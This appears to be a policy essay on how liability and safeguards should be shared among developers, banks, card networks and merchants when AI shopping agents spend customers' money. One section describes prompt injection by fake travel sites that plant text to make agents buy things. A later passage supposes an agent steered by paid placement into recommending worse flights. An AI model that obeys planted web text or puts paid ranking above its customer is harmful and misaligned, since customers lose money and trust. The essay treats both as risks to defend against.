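OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet say the company "does not assume any liability" for purchases made with it, according to Digital Royalty. If a court rejected that clause, OpenAI's general terms would still limit how much the customer could recover. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' terms, puts the limit at $100 or what the customer paid OpenAI over the past 12 months, whichever is more. A customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, half the price of the Lisbon ticket, but the limit for Wallet users would be higher because they currently need the more expensive Pro plan.

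The terms also exclude indirect losses, which might include the cost of missing a wedding because the ticket was for the wrong day. ConductAtlas finds similar clauses at 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so OpenAI's are ordinary for software, although most software doesn't spend its users' money.

The disclaimer is easier to defend while customers approve every basket, because someone who confirms a ticket for 9 May has had a chance to notice the date. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, expects that safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI. If customers approve only the instruction, the developer's software will make the final choice, and it will be much harder to justify making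 them pay for a bad one.

OpenAI also says websites need to avoid blocking agents by accident, and payment and risk systems need to recognise agents' legitimate purchases. These requests are reasonable, since OpenAI can't retrain a bank's fraud model. Meeting them would get more payments approved, including payments made when an agent buys the wrong ticket.

### Merchants, networks and a New York attorney

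British online retailers seem to want clearer rules more than they want to keep agents out. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at these companies. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed. In a paper described by The Payments Association, the payment processor Ecommpay argues that processors should provide the missing safeguards. Ecommpay would benefit if merchants agreed. It also says consumers want spending limits, easy refunds and a person to talk to when something goes wrong, which is hard to dispute.

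The card networks present themselves as the companies customers already trust. In a May 2026 Harris Poll survey that Visa paid for, 23% of American consumers said they would trust AI to handle payments, and 61% said they would if Visa secured the transaction. People who trust Visa to stop thieves may not realise that it doesn't check the dates of a flight an agent books. Visa's rules already require registered providers to enforce customers' limits, but they hold the cardholder responsible for what the agent does.

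The New York enforcement attorney who wants AI providers to bear losses was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. According to PYMNTS, the attorney's principle applies when software exceeds its instructions. The principle clearly covers the $700 fare and probably the 9 May ticket. It doesn't obviously cover the non-refundable ticket with an eleven-hour layover, which broke none of the customer's instructions.

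Wagman would settle liability in advance, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and points out that companies can price and insure a risk once they know who bears it. Wagman also doubts that the companies writing the technical standards will settle it themselves, because each would rather another bore the loss. The companies' terms so far support that view.

The company that can prevent a loss most cheaply differs from check to check. A company can do a check only if it has the necessary information and can act before the money is gone. It also matters whether the company could cover the loss if the check failed.

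### Identifying the agent

This check has to start with the developer, because only the developer can sign its agent's web requests, and each signature takes almost no computing power. But criminals can sign requests too, so someone independent has to find out who controls the signing key. A card network can do this once for every shop and bank that uses it, while a small shop would have to research each unfamiliar developer.

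An opinion article in American Banker warns that the industry is moving faster on accepting agents' payments than on identifying agents. It compares this to the early years of online shopping, when card fraud grew because fraud prevention came later. The comparison fits stolen cards well but applies less to misdirected purchases.

The developer should sign its agent's requests, the network should vet the developer, and the merchant's bot filter should check the signature. If a network registers a company that turns out to be a front for thieves, the network should bear the fraud losses, because merchants and issuers had no practical way to check the company themselves.

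### Verifying the customer

The issuer checked the customer's identity when it opened the account, and knows which phone the customer normally uses. The developer knows only that somebody logged in to its app. But the developer may be the first to notice that a stranger has taken over that login, before the agent has started shopping.

The issuer should verify the customer when they enrol a card or raise a limit, directly or through a wallet, and should bear the loss if it accepts the wrong person. The developer should protect its own accounts and avoid handling banking passwords. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest American banks now turn away agents that use a customer's login. That policy is reasonable for shopping, whatever the banks' motives, because a login gives an agent far more access than it needs to buy a plane ticket.

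### Capturing the instruction

The customer talks to the agent, so the agent's developer is the only company that can turn "8 to 12 May" into conditions that other companies can check. It can also ask the customer to clarify an unclear request.

Wagman wants mandates to include the customer's priorities and the situations in which the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The developer could have prevented the first two mistakes by having the agent record the dates and ask what "near the beach" meant. The airline is partly responsible for the third, because it knew what it was taking out of the fare.

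The best argument for involving a bank or wallet is that it has no stake in how well the agent understood the request. A wallet can show the customer the final conditions on its own screen and collect the signature. The developer should still be responsible for translating the request into those conditions, since a wallet can clearly display a date that the agent got wrong.

### Enforcing limits

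A developer can apply a price limit earlier than anyone else, before the agent wastes time on fares the customer can't afford. But a limit inside the agent's software may fail at the same time as the agent. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, notes that payment systems are designed to give the same result for the same input. Language models don't reliably do that, so the limit that protects the customer's money should be outside the model.

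Suppose customers want a $500 monthly cap on everything their agents spend. A network might build this for $5 million and run it for $1 million a year. Alternatively, each of 50,000 merchants could spend $2,000 building the same cap and $300 a year running it. These figures are invented for illustration. A faulty agent then buys a $480 ticket from each of two airlines:

| | One cap at the network | A cap at every merchant |
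|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $5 million | $100 million |
| Cost to run for five years | $5 million | $75 million |
| Total cost | $10 million | $175 million |
| First $480 ticket | Approve | Approve |
| Second $480 ticket | Decline, because the total would be $960 | Approve |

The merchants' version would be cheaper only if fewer than about 2,900 merchants needed it. Even then it wouldn't work, because neither airline can see what the customer has spent at the other. Fixing that would require merchants to share their customers' spending with one another, which would be worse for privacy and competition.

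The network's cap can fail too. If the agent paid for one ticket with a Visa card and the other with a Mastercard, each network would see only $480. A wallet that holds both cards could add the payments together, so it should also apply the cap. The merchant should check only what the others can't see, such as whether the basket contains an extra seat reservation.

### Resisting manipulation by web pages

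When a fake travel site contains text meant to fool agents, the agent's developer can protect every customer with one software update. The developer can do this because it decides what the model reads and what the model may do afterwards, while a bank sees only the resulting payment.

Other companies can still help. Marketplaces can look for instructions hidden in the product descriptions and reviews that strangers post. An acquirer can investigate a new travel shop before letting it take cards, and already bears the loss if the shop disappears with customers' money. A developer could fairly argue that it shouldn't pay for a scam that a careless acquirer made possible.

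The developer should have the main responsibility for preventing prompt injection, but nobody should rely on it to succeed every time, since even AP2's designers assume that prevention is infeasible. If planted text makes an agent buy something, the developer should cover whatever the bank can't recover from the shop or its acquirer. That would give the developer a reason to keep improving its defences even when customers can't tell how good they are.

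### Spotting unusual spending

The issuing bank knows the customer's spending across many shops and can decline a payment within seconds, so it is the natural one to judge whether a purchase is unusual for that customer. But some attacks look normal within any one account. If a fake travel site fools 1,000 customers' agents in a night, and those customers use 200 different banks, each bank sees about five payments. An agent developer whose software placed all 1,000 orders would see a sudden rush of orders to a site that nobody had used the day before.

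Developers should therefore monitor their agents as a group, pause purchases when they see such a pattern, and warn the networks, which they can do without sharing any conversations. Issuers should still decide whether to approve each payment, and existing card rules should still determine who bears the fraud loss. But a developer that fails to act on an obvious pattern should share the resulting losses.

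### Keeping evidence

The audit trail the six banks want could be stored in separate parts instead of one central archive. A central archive would make disputes easier to resolve, but it would also hold a very detailed record of people's lives, which would make it a target for thieves.

Each company should keep its own part of the record, with a shared reference such as AP2's basket hash to link the parts, and the customer should get a copy of the instruction. The developer should release only the relevant messages, and only when the customer opens a dispute. The companies need to keep these records until the deadline for disputes has passed, which for a flight may be long after Visa's 120 days. If a company can't produce its part, it should lose the dispute on that point, so that no company benefits from losing a record that would hurt its case.

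### Repaying the customer

The six banks found that customers don't know whom to approach when something goes wrong. The customer's own bank is the best place to go, because it already handles disputes and can afford to wait for the money while others argue about a $480 ticket. Deciding whom the bank should charge afterwards is harder.

Developers can reasonably argue that they shouldn't have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch. Customers may also give vague instructions and then blame the agent, and one bad update might put a small developer out of business. The argument for charging developers is that only they control how the agent interprets a request and can make it more accurate.

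The cost to developers of refunding agents' mistakes depends heavily on whether shops accept returns. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of orders wrong and the average order is $218, as in Forter's data. Refunding every mistake would cost the developer about $1.09 per order. If shops gave full refunds on four out of five wrong items, that would fall to about 22 cents. With a 5% error rate and the same returns, the cost would be $2.18 per order, so developers with error-prone agents would pay far more than those with accurate ones.

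Under a workable rule, the developer would pay when a purchase contradicts something the customer clearly asked for, as the 9 May ticket does. The customer would pay when a purchase conflicts with a preference they never mentioned, such as a dislike of long layovers, unless the developer had promised to ask about it. For an unclear case like the $45 suitcase, splitting the loss equally would probably cost less than investigating. The merchant would pay if it failed to deliver the product or misdescribed it.

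The networks could put this into practice by adding a dispute condition for purchases that contradict the recorded instruction. The issuer would then charge the registered provider instead of the merchant, and providers would have to accept such charges to get agent tokens. American Express's protection for cardholders shows that at least one network is willing to back agents' purchases. Networks could also require developers to carry insurance or leave a deposit, so that refunds wouldn't depend on a start-up having enough cash.

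| Check | Who has the best information | Main responsibility | Supporting work | Who pays if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent | Developer | Network | Developer signs; merchant's filter checks | Network, for a sham registration |
| Verifying the customer | Issuer | Issuer, directly or through a wallet | Developer protects its accounts | Issuer |
| Capturing the instruction | Developer | Developer | Wallet shows the terms and collects the signature | Developer |
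| Enforcing limits | Network and wallet | Network and wallet | Merchant checks the basket | Whoever let the payment through |
| Resisting manipulation | Developer | Developer | Marketplaces and acquirers look for fraud | Dishonest shop or its acquirer, then developer |
| Spotting unusual spending | Issuer for a customer, developer for an agent | Issuer | Developer monitors its agents as a group | Issuer or merchant, under card rules |
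| Keeping evidence | Each company has part | Each company | Customer gets a copy | Whoever can't produce its record |
| Repaying the customer | Issuer | Issuer | Merchant cancels or accepts a return | Whoever was responsible for the failed check |

### Developers judging their own work

Under this arrangement, banks and merchants would check the price or product in an ordinary purchase against conditions they had received, without needing to see the conversation. Disputes would be harder to settle, because the developer holds the conversation needed to decide whether it has to pay.

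The customer's copy helps, especially if the software sends it to the customer's phone before the agent starts shopping, because any later edit by the developer would then be easy to spot. But most customers will never open a dispute over a cheap purchase, so refunds alone won't show how often an agent goes wrong. Independent tests could measure that. If testers gave an agent 1,000 requests like the Lisbon one and it got 20 wrong, the true error rate for such requests would probably be between 1.2% and 3.1%. Testers could use simulated shops to keep the cost down, and would have to repeat the test after major updates.

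A developer may also have a financial reason to let its agent choose badly. If sellers start paying for better placement, the agent might recommend a worse flight that still meets every condition in the mandate. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty, similar to the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers. This duty would cover cases that a mandate can't, but it would be hard to enforce without access to the ranking system. A test that compares an agent's choices with and without paid placement would be a good start.

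### What small shops would have to do

A small shop can't afford a team to study agents, and it wouldn't need one under this arrangement. It would need a bot filter that reads signatures and a checkout that keeps a proper record of each order, which its website host and payment processor can supply. Ecommpay's case for processors is persuasive here, even though it is a sales pitch, because a processor with 10,000 shops can build a mandate check once and spread the cost among them.

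The shop would still have to provide information that only it has, such as accurate product details and refund terms that software can read. It would also still bear some fraud losses when nobody authenticates the customer. But it would no longer lose a chargeback because an agent misunderstood a request, which is the new risk a small merchant can do least about.

### Registries that shut out rivals

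Whoever controls a registry of agents can use it to keep out competitors as well as criminals. An agent could save its customer or the merchant money by paying by bank transfer instead of card, but the card network would lose its fee. If that network also decides which agents are trustworthy, developers may hesitate to offer the cheaper option. The six banks' warning about payment methods with weaker protection is fair, but it also favours cards.

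Large shops have a similar conflict. A marketplace with its own shopping agent could require every outside agent to sign its requests and then use the signatures to block those agents, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests. The banks' principles would let both consumers and merchants choose which AI shopping services to use, but they don't settle whose choice prevails when a customer chooses Muse and a shop refuses it.

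Expensive entry requirements can exclude rivals even if nobody intends it. A $50,000 security audit costs five cents per customer for a developer with a million customers, but $50 per customer for one with 1,000.

Bank Underground asks whether a central body should mandate agent identity, much as public rules require banks to identify their customers but leave the checking to the banks. That model could work well here, with a regulator setting the criteria and several registries applying them. Registries would have to explain refusals and allow appeals, and networks would have to accept agents from any approved registry. Audit requirements could increase with an agent's spending limit, so that new developers could start with small purchases.

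The registry should confirm only who runs the agent and which tests it has passed. Each shop could still refuse agents, but a dominant marketplace should have to apply the same published conditions to its own agent as to everyone else's. These rules would help new developers compete but make it somewhat easier for a bad one to get in. With low starting limits and a deposit, that risk is probably acceptable.

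### Agents with no company behind them

Some people will run an open-source agent on their own computer, with no developer that could register it or pay for its mistakes. Holding the volunteers who wrote the code liable would be unfair, since they don't control how people use it, and would probably end many of these projects. Banning these agents wouldn't work, because they can fill in a checkout page like any other browser.

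A wallet could sponsor unregistered agents instead. It would verify the customer and issue a card number that has a low spending limit and works at only one shop. The payment would carry a marker showing that an unregistered agent was involved, and merchants could decide whether to accept the payment. If a company hosted the agent for customers or charged for it, the company would count as the developer and take on a developer's duties.

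Someone who runs the agent entirely by themselves would keep their legal protection against theft but would have to pay for the agent's mistakes, much as they pay for their own today when they book a flight for the wrong date. The wallet should make this clear before they start, because they may assume that a free agent comes with the same refund as a paid one.
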